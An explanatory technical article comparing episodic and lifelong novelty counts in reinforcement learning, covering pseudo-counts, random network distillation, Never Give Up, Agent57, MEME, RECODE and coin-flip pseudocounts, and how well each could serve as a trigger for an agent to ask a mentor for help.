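# Episodic and lifelong novelty counts as measures of what an agent does not know

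## Visit counts, episodes and what an agent has yet to learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting in an environment and receiving a numerical reward. Many such agents count how often they have met each situation, which gives a measure of novelty that is high for situations they have rarely seen. Researchers mostly use this measure to make agents explore, though some use it to decide when an agent should hold back or ask for help. Both uses depend on the period the count covers. For example, an agent might enter a room that it has entered ten thousand times in training, but not yet today. The room is familiar if the count covers all of training, but new if the count began this morning.

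The usual mathematical model here is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes the environment as a set of states. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning changes the policy so that total reward rises. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze. Each episode runs from a start state to an end, and then a reset returns the environment to a start state. The agent keeps its policy after a reset, including everything learned so far.

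"Today" in the example stands for the current episode. The lifelong count, N, is the number of times the agent has visited a state in all of training. The episodic count, N_e, is the number of visits in the current episode, so it returns to zero at every reset. For the room, N is 10,000 and N_e is 0. Papers use different names for the two kinds of novelty. *Deep Curiosity Search* (Stanton and Clune, 2018) calls them "across-training" and "intra-life" novelty, while *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) calls the lifelong kind global. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) describes almost exactly the case of the room. Under the episodic part of its agent's reward, a state with thousands of past visits earns as much as a completely new one if both are equally new to the current episode.

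### The novelty bonus and its square root

An agent that starts out acting at random will learn little if rewards are rare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a standard test of exploration, rewards are hundreds of steps apart. The common remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward for reaching rarely visited states. The agent maximises r + αb, where r is the environment's reward, b is the bonus and α is a constant that weights the bonus. The bonus is usually 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited the state.

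The square root comes from statistics. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, considered an agent that has taken an action in a given state n times and averaged the rewards, each between 0 and 1. By a standard inequality, the true mean lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of that average with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, this margin is 1.36 after one try, which is uninformative because it exceeds the range of possible rewards. It falls to 0.14 after a hundred tries and 0.014 after ten thousand. Only n changes as the agent learns, so the margin is a constant divided by √n. Strehl and Littman's algorithm adds a similar term, β/√n with a chosen constant β, to the estimated value of each action, so it treats an uncertain action as about as good as it could plausibly be given the data. They proved that, with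 high probability, the agent acts nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps.

Some researchers have also tried a bonus of 1/N, which shrinks faster. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Kolter and Ng that no bonus bounded by a multiple of 1/N can have such a guarantee, because the agent explores too little.

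Later work that borrows the formula often omits two details of the original result. Strehl and Littman counted state-action pairs, whereas many later bonuses count only states, so a room can score as familiar even if the agent has never tried one of its doors. Their agent also acts in a single run without resets, so their n is a lifelong count, and the proof does not justify replacing it with N_e.

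### Counting when nothing repeats

Exact counts work when there are few states. When the state is a camera image or a screen of pixels, changing a single pixel makes a new state, so almost every state has a count of zero, as Bellemare and colleagues observe. Badia and colleagues built a small maze that isolates this problem. It has 21 by 21 squares, and each piece of wall takes one of five colours at random at every step. An agent in this maze will probably never see the same picture twice, even if it stands still.

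Bellemare and colleagues' answer was the pseudo-count. It needs a density model, a program that assigns each image a probability on the strength of the images so far. Let ρ be the probability the model gives to an image x, and ρ′ the probability it gives after one more showing of x. If these were plain frequencies, ρ would equal N̂/n̂ and ρ′ would equal (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1), for some count N̂ and some total n̂. Solving the two equations gives

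N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ),

and this N̂ is the pseudo-count. Say the model puts an image at 1/100. If one more showing lifts that to 2/101, the pseudo-count is 1; if the showing lifts it only to 11/1001, the pseudo-count is 10. A model that hardly moves has, in effect, already met many similar images.

Bellemare and colleagues tried this on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew in step with the real count. But it remained a fraction of the real count, and the ratio between the pseudo-counts of common and rare events also differed from the true ratio. These errors do little harm to exploration, since a constant rescales the bonus anyway. In Montezuma's Revenge, their agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. The errors matter more for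 a rule such as "ask for help below ten visits", because ten pseudo-visits may stand for hundreds of real ones.

Another way to avoid the problem is to change what the agent counts. In their simplest experiments, Henaff and colleagues count only the agent's map coordinates. When no one can pick out the right features by hand, a neural network can learn an embedding, which turns each observation into a short vector so that similar situations lie close together. Badia and colleagues train theirs to infer each action from the observations before and after it. Wall colours don't help with that task, so the embedding tends to leave them out. Their agent then estimates N_e from the current vector's nearest neighbours in a memory that starts each episode empty.

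Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, does without a count altogether. It uses two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into an arbitrary vector. The predictor network trains on the observations the agent meets and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, which is small for observations like those already met and large for unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors on zeros mixed with varying numbers of some other digit, and the error on fresh images of that other digit fell as its number in the training set rose. Nothing resets the predictor between episodes, so RND is a lifelong measure. (Burda and colleagues do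 contrast "episodic" with "non-episodic" agents, but they mean whether the sum of future bonuses stops at "game over", not how the agent measures novelty.)

RND's error is only loosely related to visit counts. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, point out that the error is a distance in a learned space, and that how fast it falls with repeated visits depends on how the network trains. According to *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024), RND's bonuses can also differ between states at the start of training, even though the agent has visited none of them.

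### Ignorance and randomness

To be cautious at the right moments, an agent needs a measure of its own ignorance, and prediction error alone is not enough. After ten thousand tosses of a coin, an agent knows the odds to within about one and a half percentage points but still cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would reduce, and the rest, called aleatoric, is randomness in the world. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) separate the two by taking a predictor's total expected squared error and subtracting the error that the best possible predictor would still make. They call the remainder epistemic.

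In exploration research, mistaking randomness for ignorance is called the noisy-TV problem. An agent that earns a bonus for failing to predict the next image will watch a television showing static indefinitely. A visit count avoids this problem if the agent recognises all static as the same state, but not if it counts raw images, because every frame of static is new. RND avoids the problem more neatly because its prediction target is a fixed, deterministic function of the observation. Burda and colleagues list four sources of prediction error: too little data, randomness, a model unable to represent the answer, and training that fails to find the best predictor. RND's design removes the second and third, but error from imperfect training remains mixed with error from too little data, which is the ignorance one wants to measure.

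Later theory has strengthened the case that RND's error measures ignorance. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, proved that the expected error is proportional to the variance of a deep ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and train on the same data. Disagreement among these networks is a widely used estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The proof holds for infinitely wide networks that have finished training, but an exploring agent's predictor is finite and still learning. The theorem therefore helps explain why RND works, but it is weaker evidence that any particular error value is accurate.

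Counts have a limitation too, because they ignore how noisy each state is. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues describe two distributions with the same mean and equal uncertainty about both means, but one is noisier than the other. An agent is likely to learn more from a new sample of the less noisy one. It therefore knows more after fifty visits to a less noisy state than after fifty visits to a noisier one, but the count-based measure, 1/√50, is the same for both.

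### Seeking novelty and backing away from it

Exploration relies on resets to undo the agent's mistakes. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study mistakes that can't be undone, such as crashing a self-driving car. Their agent can ask a mentor for help at any step, and the mentor, a person or another program, shows what it would do in the current state. The agent should ask when the situation is unfamiliar, meaning that its current state is far from any it has experienced before. Assuming that what the agent learns in one state carries over to nearby ones, they proved that the agent can come to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

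A trigger is a rule that decides when an agent should ask for help. It compares a signal with a threshold and, when the signal crosses it, lets a mentor choose the action or makes the agent act cautiously. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give an example in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world also allows for a very bad reward, −L. Long experience of good rewards makes −L look unlikely in familiar circumstances. In novel ones the agent cannot rule it out, so the value it predicts for its own plan falls, and a mentor chooses the action whenever that value is −1 or lower. The signal is a predicted value rather than a count, and Ebtekar and Cohen support the method with proofs rather than an experiment. Novelty leads this agent to avoid a situation or leave it to the mentor, whereas a novelty bonus would draw an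 agent towards it.

Plaut and colleagues allow no resets, and Ebtekar and Cohen's agent likewise acts in one continuing history. Training is then a single episode and N_e equals N, so neither set of theorems establishes which count a trigger should use when there are resets. The choice matters only when the two counts differ. The table shows where they do by scoring three states with 1/√(count + 1). Adding one keeps the score finite for an unvisited state; Bellemare and colleagues add 0.01 to their pseudo-counts for the same purpose.

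| State | N | N_e | Lifelong score, 1/√(N + 1) | Episodic score, 1/√(N_e + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar room, not yet entered this episode | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| State never seen before | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| State first met this episode, now visited 50 times | 50 | 50 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The two scores differ only for the familiar room, where the episodic score is a hundred times the lifelong one. The episodic bonus gives an explorer as much reason to enter that room as to enter one it has never seen, while the lifelong bonus gives it almost none. An agent that calls its mentor when the score exceeds 0.5 would call at the door of the familiar room if it used the episodic score, but not if it used the lifelong one. Because N_e never exceeds N, an episodic score based on exact counts can make a familiar state look new, but it can't make a new state look familiar.

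Learned measures also make the last row harder to interpret. An episodic memory records each visit immediately, but Badia and colleagues note that RND changes slowly because it depends on gradual training. After fifty visits in one episode, a state's episodic novelty may already be low while RND's error has barely changed. In the first row, the low lifelong score is good evidence of knowledge only if the room is the same one as before. That is doubtful when the environment generates a new map for every episode, as in many of the games Henaff and colleagues study.

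## How Never Give Up and Agent57 measure novelty within an episode

An agent that plays from pixels has no exact episodic count, because almost every screen is new. Never Give Up (NGU), which Badia and colleagues built in 2020, estimates N_e from a memory of the current episode, turns the estimate into a novelty bonus, and multiplies the bonus by a lifelong factor from RND. Two later agents, Agent57 and MEME, kept the bonus almost unchanged. All three use it to explore, and none asks a mentor for help. Anyone who wanted an episodic trigger for asking for help in an agent that sees images would probably still start from this algorithm, though some details that are harmless in a bonus would cause problems in a trigger.

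### An embedding of what the agent controls

The bonus depends on distances between observations, and these distances should not be affected by changes unrelated to the agent, like the random wall colours in the small maze. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech, Piot and colleagues, 2020), an announcement for general readers from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the example of pedestrians and vehicles in a busy city.

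NGU's embedding tends to leave such changes out because it learns by inferring the agent's actions, a set-up called an inverse dynamics model. The same network f turns each of two successive observations, x_t and x_{t+1}, into a vector. A second, smaller network takes both vectors and gives a probability for each action the agent might have taken in between. Training raises the probability of the action it did take. The bonus uses only f, which serves as the embedding.

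The training depends on a correct record of the agent's actions. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) tested MEME, the agent they introduced in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, with "sticky actions", a common variation in which the game ignores the agent's choice on a fraction of the steps. The record then sometimes contains an action that never happened. With sticky actions, MEME needed 505 million frames instead of 390 million to pass the human baseline in all 57 games of the Atari benchmark, and its mean score was somewhat lower. Kapturowski and colleagues attribute the lower score to the incorrect action records, though they did not test a version without them.

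Such an embedding suits exploration, where the aim is to find out what the agent can bring about, but it is riskier to use for deciding when the agent should be cautious. The agent's actions do not affect an oncoming car, so f(x) may contain very little information about the car, and a street with the car in it may then be treated as the same street without it.

### From distances to a count

The agent stores the vectors from the current episode in a memory, M, and empties it at each reset. M has 30,000 slots, and once it is full each new vector overwrites the oldest. An Atari episode lasts at most 30 minutes, or 27,000 steps at four frames per step, so M can hold a whole episode. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that in both NGU and Agent57 the copy of f that supplies the vectors changes once per episode. All the vectors in M therefore come from the same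 version of the network and are comparable, whereas a memory that was never emptied would mix vectors from many versions.

At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It computes f(x_t) and finds the k = 10 vectors in M that lie nearest to it.
2. It updates a running average, d_m², with the squared distances to these neighbours, and divides each squared distance by that average. A result of 1 means a typical distance.
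3. It subtracts ξ = 0.008 from each result and replaces anything negative with zero. This leaves a number d_n for each neighbour, and tiny differences vanish.
4. It converts each d_n into a similarity, K = ε/(d_n + ε), with ε = 0.0001. This function, called the kernel, is 1 for a neighbour that counts as identical and close to 0 for a distant one.
5. It adds up the ten similarities and computes the episodic bonus given below.
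6. It stores f(x_t) in M.

The bonus is

r_ep = 1/(√ΣK + c), with c = 0.001.

Here ΣK stands in for N_e. If each earlier visit to the state had a similarity of 1 and everything else had 0, ΣK would equal the number of visits, up to ten, and the bonus would be 1/√N_e. The constant c only prevents division by zero.

Suppose all ten neighbours lie at the typical distance. Each squared distance divided by the average is 1, and subtracting ξ leaves 0.992. The kernel gives 0.0001/0.9921, or about 0.0001, for each neighbour, and the ten values sum to about 0.001. The square root of that is 0.032, so the bonus is 1/0.033, or about 30. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

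| The ten nearest neighbours | ΣK, for ε = 0.0001 | Bonus, for ε = 0.0001 | Bonus, for ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the typical distance | 0.001 | 30.5 | 9.9 |
| All at half the typical distance | 0.004 | 15.3 | 4.9 |
| All at a tenth of the typical distance | 0.48 | 1.4 | 0.55 |
| One exact match, nine at the typical distance | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Four exact matches, six at the typical distance | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
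| Ten exact matches | 10.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The last column is there because Never Give Up reports two values of ε, 0.001 in the text and 0.0001 in the table of settings. Agent57's settings also list 0.0001, so the code probably uses that value. The choice changes the bonus for a new state by a factor of three but makes almost no difference for a state with exact matches. A new state therefore earns thirty times as much as a state visited once before mainly because of a hand-chosen constant, and the ratio does not estimate how much the agent has left to learn there.

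The kernel is almost a yes-or-no test. Because of ξ, any neighbour within about 9 per cent of the typical distance counts as an exact match, but at 10 per cent the similarity is only 0.05.

The estimated count also cannot exceed ten, because it is a sum of ten terms that are each at most 1. The bonus is therefore 0.32 after ten visits and still 0.32 after a thousand. Each time step counts as a visit, so an Atari agent that stands still reaches ten in two-thirds of a second. The cap does little harm to exploration, since a new state still earns nearly a hundred times the minimum bonus. But it limits rules that use the count to trigger an action. An agent that asks for help until its estimated count for a state reaches fifty within an episode would never stop asking.

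(The algorithm includes a further cutoff, which sets the bonus to zero if √ΣK + c is greater than 8. With ten neighbours that quantity can't rise above 3.17, so under the printed settings the cutoff does nothing. It would have an effect if it applied to ΣK before the square root.)

Dividing by the running average allows one set of constants to work in games whose embeddings have very different typical distances, but it also makes the measure relative. If an agent enters a region where states are much further apart than usual, the first few states there score above 30. The average then rises and the scores drift back to about 30, although the agent knows no more about the region than before. The agent still has an incentive to explore, but if it needed the scores to decide when to be cautious, it would lose the signal that this region is stranger than the rest.

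The score also causes a problem just after a reset, when M holds fewer than ten vectors. Applied literally, the formula gives 1/c = 1,000 for an empty memory and about 91 for a single neighbour at the typical distance. A trigger based on this score would call the mentor at the start of every episode, wherever the agent was.

Swings of this size cause problems even in exploration. DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, has its own version of NGU. According to its documentation, the episodic bonus varies drastically between environments and between stages of training, and using it directly can easily make learning unstable. The library therefore rescales the bonus in each training batch so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. Its developers report that the choice of rescaling has a very large effect on results. After this rescaling, a state's score depends on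 which other states are in the same batch, so a fixed threshold would not mean the same thing from one batch to the next.

### The lifelong multiplier

RND enters as a multiplier. Let e be RND's error on the current observation, and let μ and σ be the running mean and standard deviation of that error. The agent computes

α = 1 + (e − μ)/σ

and then the full bonus,

r = r_ep × min(max(α, 1), 5).

An observation with an average error has α = 1 and leaves the episodic bonus as it is. An error one standard deviation above the mean doubles the bonus, and an error four or more standard deviations above the mean multiplies it by five. (Kapturowski and colleagues print the formula for α without the "1 +". On that version an error must be more than one standard deviation above the mean before it has any effect. They don't present this as a change, so it may be a slip.)

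Because the multiplier never falls below 1, lifelong familiarity can't push the bonus below its episodic value. The room with ten thousand past visits still earns about 30 on the first entry of a new episode. Badia and colleagues intended the bonus to make the agent "repeatedly revisit all states in its environment". They object that under a lifelong bonus, a state's novelty disappears permanently and the agent has no incentive to go back, even if the state leads to places where it still has a lot to learn. Puigdomènech and colleagues describe a related difficulty in Montezuma's Revenge. A lifelong measure has to learn at the right speed, because the agent must be able to get beyond the first room reliably by the time the measure rates that room as familiar. If it can't, the bonus is gone and the agent has only random actions left to explore with.

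This is a sound reason to reward an agent for returning to a familiar room, but it has nothing to do with whether the agent knows the room. The full bonus can rank states in nearly the reverse order of the agent's ignorance. Suppose an agent has spent ten steps in a state it had never met before this episode, and RND's error there is still so high that the multiplier is at its maximum of 5. The full bonus is then 0.32 × 5, or 1.6, while the bonus for the familiar room is about 30 when the agent enters it. An agent that asked its mentor for help whenever the bonus exceeded 10 would ask on entering the room it had visited ten thousand times, but not in the state it had first met less than a second earlier.

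### Taking RND away, and keeping the memory longer

NGU trains 32 policies together. Each maximises the game's own reward plus β times the bonus, where β ranges from 0, for a policy that pursues only the score, to 0.3, for the most exploratory one. To measure what the lifelong factor contributes, Badia and colleagues also trained the agent without RND, keeping only the episodic bonus, both with 32 policies and with one. The table gives results from three games where rewards are rare. It also includes an average human score and the score of R2D2, the agent that NGU extends, both from Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues. Their version of R2D2 has no novelty bonus but can adjust how far ahead it plans.

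| Game | Policies in NGU | NGU with RND | NGU without RND | R2D2, no novelty bonus | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32 | 10,400 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 32 | 100,000 | 40,500 | 40,700 | 69,571 |
| Pitfall! | 1 | 9,400 | 15,200 | 0 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, NGU with only the episodic bonus scored about as well as R2D2 with no novelty bonus. The R2D2 scores come from a different paper with a different set-up, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the benefit of seeking novelty in those two games depended on the lifelong factor. In Pitfall!, the episodic bonus was enough for the version without RND to pass the human score comfortably. According to Puigdomènech and colleagues, NGU was the first agent to score any points in that game without built-in knowledge of it.

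Scores in Pitfall! vary too much between runs to show that RND does harm there. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues trained NGU again for their own comparison, with RND and all 32 policies, it averaged 15,334 ± 15,107 in Pitfall!, and a gap of 6,000 points is well within that spread. In Montezuma's Revenge it averaged 19,094 ± 12,628, against 10,400 in the original runs. The drop to 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge is more convincing, because R2D2 stopped at exactly 3,000 in every run, which looks like a point in the game that is hard for agents to get past.

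Badia and colleagues also tested a version that emptied the memory only once every three episodes. It used hand-crafted features of the game state instead of the learned embedding, so any difference from the main runs could come from the features as well as from the longer memory. Because these features are fixed, a vector from two episodes ago is still comparable with a new one. The version also shows that memory length is a design choice, which can range from one episode to all of training. With a three-episode memory, a room visited in the first episode still counts as familiar in the second and third, and becomes new again in the fourth. Whether a room looks new at the start of an episode therefore depends partly on where the agent is in the cycle. That may be tolerable in a bonus, but an agent that used this measure to decide when to call a mentor could call one only because its memory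 had been emptied.

### What Agent57 and MEME changed

Agent57 kept NGU's bonus and its settings but changed what the agent does with the bonus, to address a problem that Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues demonstrated in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. An agent and a coin start at random places in the room. Stepping on the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. The agent maximises the game's reward by walking straight to the coin, but it maximises the novelty bonus by avoiding the coin, which would end the episode, and visiting as many other squares as it can. NGU used one network to learn the values of both kinds of behaviour, and as the weight on the bonus grew, even the policy with β = 0 had trouble learning to fetch the coin.

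Agent57 has two networks, one for the game's reward and one for the bonus, and adds their outputs as Q_e + βQ_i. This design solved the coin task over a much wider range of values for β. In Surround, an Atari game in which NGU had played no better than chance, the version with two networks came close to the highest possible score.

NGU also picks one of its 32 policies at random for each episode, so it goes on gathering exploratory experience in games that no longer call for it. Agent57 replaces the random choice with a controller that learns from the game scores. Apart from some random picks, the controller chooses the policy with the highest value of

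(average recent score) + b/√n,

where n is the number of times it has chosen that policy in a recent window of, for example, 160 episodes, and b is a constant. The second term is a count-based bonus of the kind that Strehl and Littman analysed, applied here to whole policies. Its count covers a period between one episode and all of training. Older results have to drop out because the agent keeps improving, which makes a policy's early scores a poor guide to what it can do now.

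A third change was to train the network on longer stretches of play, 160 steps instead of 80, which helps it connect actions with distant consequences.

With these changes, Agent57 became the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. It did so in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for the last, Skiing. At 60 frames a second, that is about 41 years of continuous play. The result made NGU's bonus well known, but R2D2 with the new controller and no novelty bonus beat the human benchmark in 54 games, all except Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye.

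MEME reached the same mark in 2022 after 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, 200 times less experience than Agent57 needed. Kapturowski and colleagues kept the episodic bonus and mainly changed how the agent learns from its data. For example, MEME trains all of its policies on every stretch of experience, whereas Agent57 trained only the policy that had produced it. They tested their additions by removing them one at a time, but did not test the two halves of the novelty bonus this way. MEME's speed is therefore evidence about efficient learning, but it gives little evidence about which count better guides exploration.

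At each step, MEME's network receives the previous step's episodic bonus and RND factor as separate inputs, in addition to their product, the combined bonus. A combined bonus of 5 may come from a state that is moderately new to the episode and familiar from training, or from one that the agent has visited once in the episode and hardly ever before. With separate inputs, a policy can in principle respond differently to the two cases, but Kapturowski and colleagues don't report whether MEME's policies do.

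Parts of NGU's bonus are still in use. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) compares two bonuses for training a language model on mathematics: RND and a nearest-neighbour score computed over a rolling store of recent correct answers. RND did better, averaging 48.9 per cent on five tests against 47.4. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) studies a bonus called E3B, which trains its embedding as NGU does and also resets at every episode, but doesn't use the ten neighbours. E3B uses each vector φ to update a running matrix C and gives a bonus of φᵀC⁻¹φ, which is large when φ points in a direction that the episode has not yet covered. If every state had a direction of its own, the bonus would be 1/(N_e + λ), where λ is a small constant, and the count N_e would keep rising after the tenth visit.

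## The case for counting over the whole of training

The case for the lifelong count is that an agent keeps its policy, value estimates and stored data after a reset. A count that indicates how much the agent knows about a state therefore has to cover the experience it learned from, most of which comes from earlier episodes. This argument is about what the agent knows, but most of the methods that apply it, and nearly all of their tests, concern exploration.

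### What a reset leaves untouched

Suppose a door in the familiar room sometimes opens and sometimes sticks, and the agent has to learn how often it opens. The agent scores each try 1 for open and 0 for stuck, and averages the scores. Let σ² be the variance of a single score. The variances of independent scores add, so the sum of N scores has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so the average has variance σ²/N. The typical error of the average is the square root of that, σ/√N.

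Here N is the number of scores in the average, whichever episodes they came from. If the agent tries the door 20 times in each of 500 episodes and averages all the scores, N is 10,000 and the typical error is at most 0.005, because σ can't exceed 0.5 when each score is 0 or 1. If it averaged only the current episode's scores, the typical error could be as high as 0.11 after all 20 tries, and at the start of the episode there would be nothing to average.

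Bayesian statistics leads to the same result. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over the possible answers, the prior, and data narrow it to a posterior. If every opening rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.29. The posterior's standard deviation is 0.10 after 14 openings in 20 tries and 0.005 after 7,000 in 10,000. The posterior from one episode is the prior for the next, so the standard deviation does not return to 0.29 after a reset.

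Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study bonuses based on information gain, the amount by which new data reduce the agent's uncertainty about its environment. They prove that these bonuses fall to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain of how the environment behaves. They also warn that a bonus that never fades may leave the trained policy different from the best one for the task. An episodic bonus never fades, because every reset restores it, so NGU has to include a policy without the bonus to pursue the score. A lifelong bonus does not require this extra policy, which makes it better suited to exploration as well as to measuring what the agent does not know.

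The formula σ/√N requires the scores to be independent, and an agent that stands at the door for 50 steps may not get 50 independent scores. If scores within each such stay have a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 scores provide only about as much information as 390 independent ones, so a raw lifelong count can greatly overstate what the agent knows. The formula also requires the door to behave the same way in every episode. If each episode brings a new lock, earlier tries provide little information about the current lock.

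### One formula over two histories

The comparison between the two counts becomes exact in a linear model. Let φ be the embedding of a state, and suppose the quantity to learn, such as the state's average reward, equals θᵀφ for unknown weights θ. Each visit gives a measurement of this quantity with noise of variance σ². The learner's prior for each weight is normal with mean zero and variance σ²/λ.

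Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of precision, the inverse of variance, because precisions add. The prior contributes λI/σ², where I is the identity matrix, and each visit contributes φφᵀ/σ². Inverting the total gives the posterior covariance of the weights, σ²(Σφφᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The posterior variance of the prediction θᵀφ is therefore σ² times

φᵀ(Σφφᵀ + λI)⁻¹φ.

This is known as the elliptical formula. When the sum runs over all the training data, the formula gives, up to the constant σ², the posterior variance of a linear model that has learned from all of it. E3B's bonus uses the same formula but sums over only the current episode. The result is still a correct posterior variance, up to the same constant, but for a model that returns to its prior at every reset instead of keeping what it has learned.

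Ordinary counts are the special case in which each state has a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Σφφᵀ is then a diagonal matrix of visit counts, and the formula reduces to 1/(N + λ) for a state visited N times. With λ = 1, the familiar room with 10,000 past visits has a lifelong variance of 0.0001. Its episodic variance is 1, the same as the prior's, when the agent enters, and 0.048 after 20 steps there. An agent that keeps its weights between episodes would be wrong to report either episodic figure as its uncertainty about the room.

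In *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the square root of the formula to find responses that a language model's training data contain little information about. For one-hot vectors, this square root is 1/√(N + λ). They prove that if the model adds this term to its estimated reward, its total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows no faster than about √T. The proof assumes that each round's data are added to the data from all earlier rounds, so it supports a lifelong count.

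The formula depends on where the agent has been but not on what it found there. If the door jams permanently after 10,000 tries, the lifelong variance stays at 0.0001 even though the agent's estimate is now badly wrong.

### A memory that runs through thousands of episodes

NGU's nearest-neighbour memory might seem to need a reset, since storing every embedding from training would take too much space. RECODE, which Saade, Kapturowski and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration*, avoids this by storing clusters of similar observations. Each cluster has a position in the embedding space and a counter, c. For a new observation at squared distance d² from a cluster, the estimated count is

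N = Σ(1 + c)K, with K = 1/(1 + d²/(εD)),

where D is a running average of squared distances to the nearest clusters and ε is a constant. The sum covers every cluster with d² below D. The bonus is 1/(√N + n₀), where n₀ is a small constant. NGU's estimated count can't exceed ten, but one RECODE cluster can represent thousands of visits.

The algorithm then updates the memory. If the nearest cluster is close enough, it absorbs the observation, which raises its counter by one and shifts its position slightly towards the new point. Otherwise the observation starts a new cluster with a fixed probability η, and if it doesn't, the nearest cluster absorbs it anyway. A distant observation therefore needs on average 1/η appearances to get its own cluster, which keeps out one-off glitches. The memory holds a fixed number of clusters (50,000 in the Atari experiments), so each new cluster replaces an old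 one. The algorithm chooses the old one at random, strongly favouring low counters, and adds its count to the nearest remaining cluster.

RECODE never resets its counters. But its embedding changes during training, so a cluster may end up at a position that observations no longer reach. To remove such clusters, the algorithm multiplies every counter by a constant γ, slightly below 1, at each step. Clusters that receive new observations survive this decay for a long time. Saade and colleagues examined the memory of the first agent to learn to reach the end of Pitfall!. Most of its clusters were older than the longest possible episode, and the oldest went back thousands of episodes.

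Saade and colleagues compared bonuses by putting each one into the same agent, MEME. With a purely episodic memory, the agent could not solve Montezuma's Revenge, and with RND alone it could not solve Pitfall!, where much of what changes on the screen is outside its control. With RECODE, which uses a single count, it solved both. Saade and colleagues also added a strip of random static to the screen in Montezuma's Revenge. The static badly reduced the agent's score with NGU's bonus, whose RND part works on the raw image, but hardly changed its average score with RECODE.

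RECODE also beat the human benchmark in six of the eight tasks in DM-HARD-8, a set of three-dimensional tasks in which the shapes, colours and positions of objects change in every episode. A long memory can therefore still be useful when episodes vary, provided that the embedding places similar situations close together. RECODE outscored NGU with either of two embeddings, although both agents did better with the one trained on longer stretches of play.

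These results show that a nearest-neighbour memory can work without resets, and that long memory helps exploration in some hard games. They don't isolate the effect of memory length, because RECODE also uses a different kernel from NGU and shares one memory among all the parallel copies of the agent. Saade and colleagues also didn't check the counts against what the policy had learned. When RECODE removes a cluster, it adds that cluster's visits to a neighbour's, so a state can look more familiar than it is. This makes little difference to an exploration bonus, but it could stop a cautious agent from asking for help.

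### Counting with coin flips

A coin-flipping network also estimates a lifelong count, but it stores the count in a neural network's weights. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) introduced the method. At each visit to a state, the algorithm flips a fair coin and records +1 or −1. After n visits, the expected square of the average flip is 1/n. With three visits, the flips all agree with probability 1/4, which gives an average of ±1 and a square of 1. Otherwise the average is ±1/3 and the square is 1/9. The expected square is therefore 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/9 = 1/3.

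The algorithm trains a network to predict the flip from the state, so it doesn't need to store an average for every state. Since the flips are random, the network's best prediction for a state is the average of that state's flips, and squaring the output gives an estimate of 1/n. Similar states share the network's weights, so they also share some of their counts.

One coin gives a very noisy estimate, so Lobel and colleagues flip 20 at each visit and average the 20 squares. By their variance formula, the estimate for a state with 100 visits is 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.003. One standard deviation either way corresponds to counts of 76 and 146. A real network will have a larger error than this, because the formula assumes perfect training, but the estimate is accurate enough to tell ten visits from a thousand.

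If the method's network is linear and uses one coin, its expected squared output is φᵀ(Σφφᵀ)⁻¹φ, which is the elliptical formula with λ = 0. The sum runs over the states in the replay buffer, the store of past experience on which the network trains, so the network counts only the history in the buffer. Lobel and colleagues note that when the buffer is too short, states with high counts drop out of it and later reappear as new. For Montezuma's Revenge, they used a buffer of 20 million states in a training run of 50 million steps.

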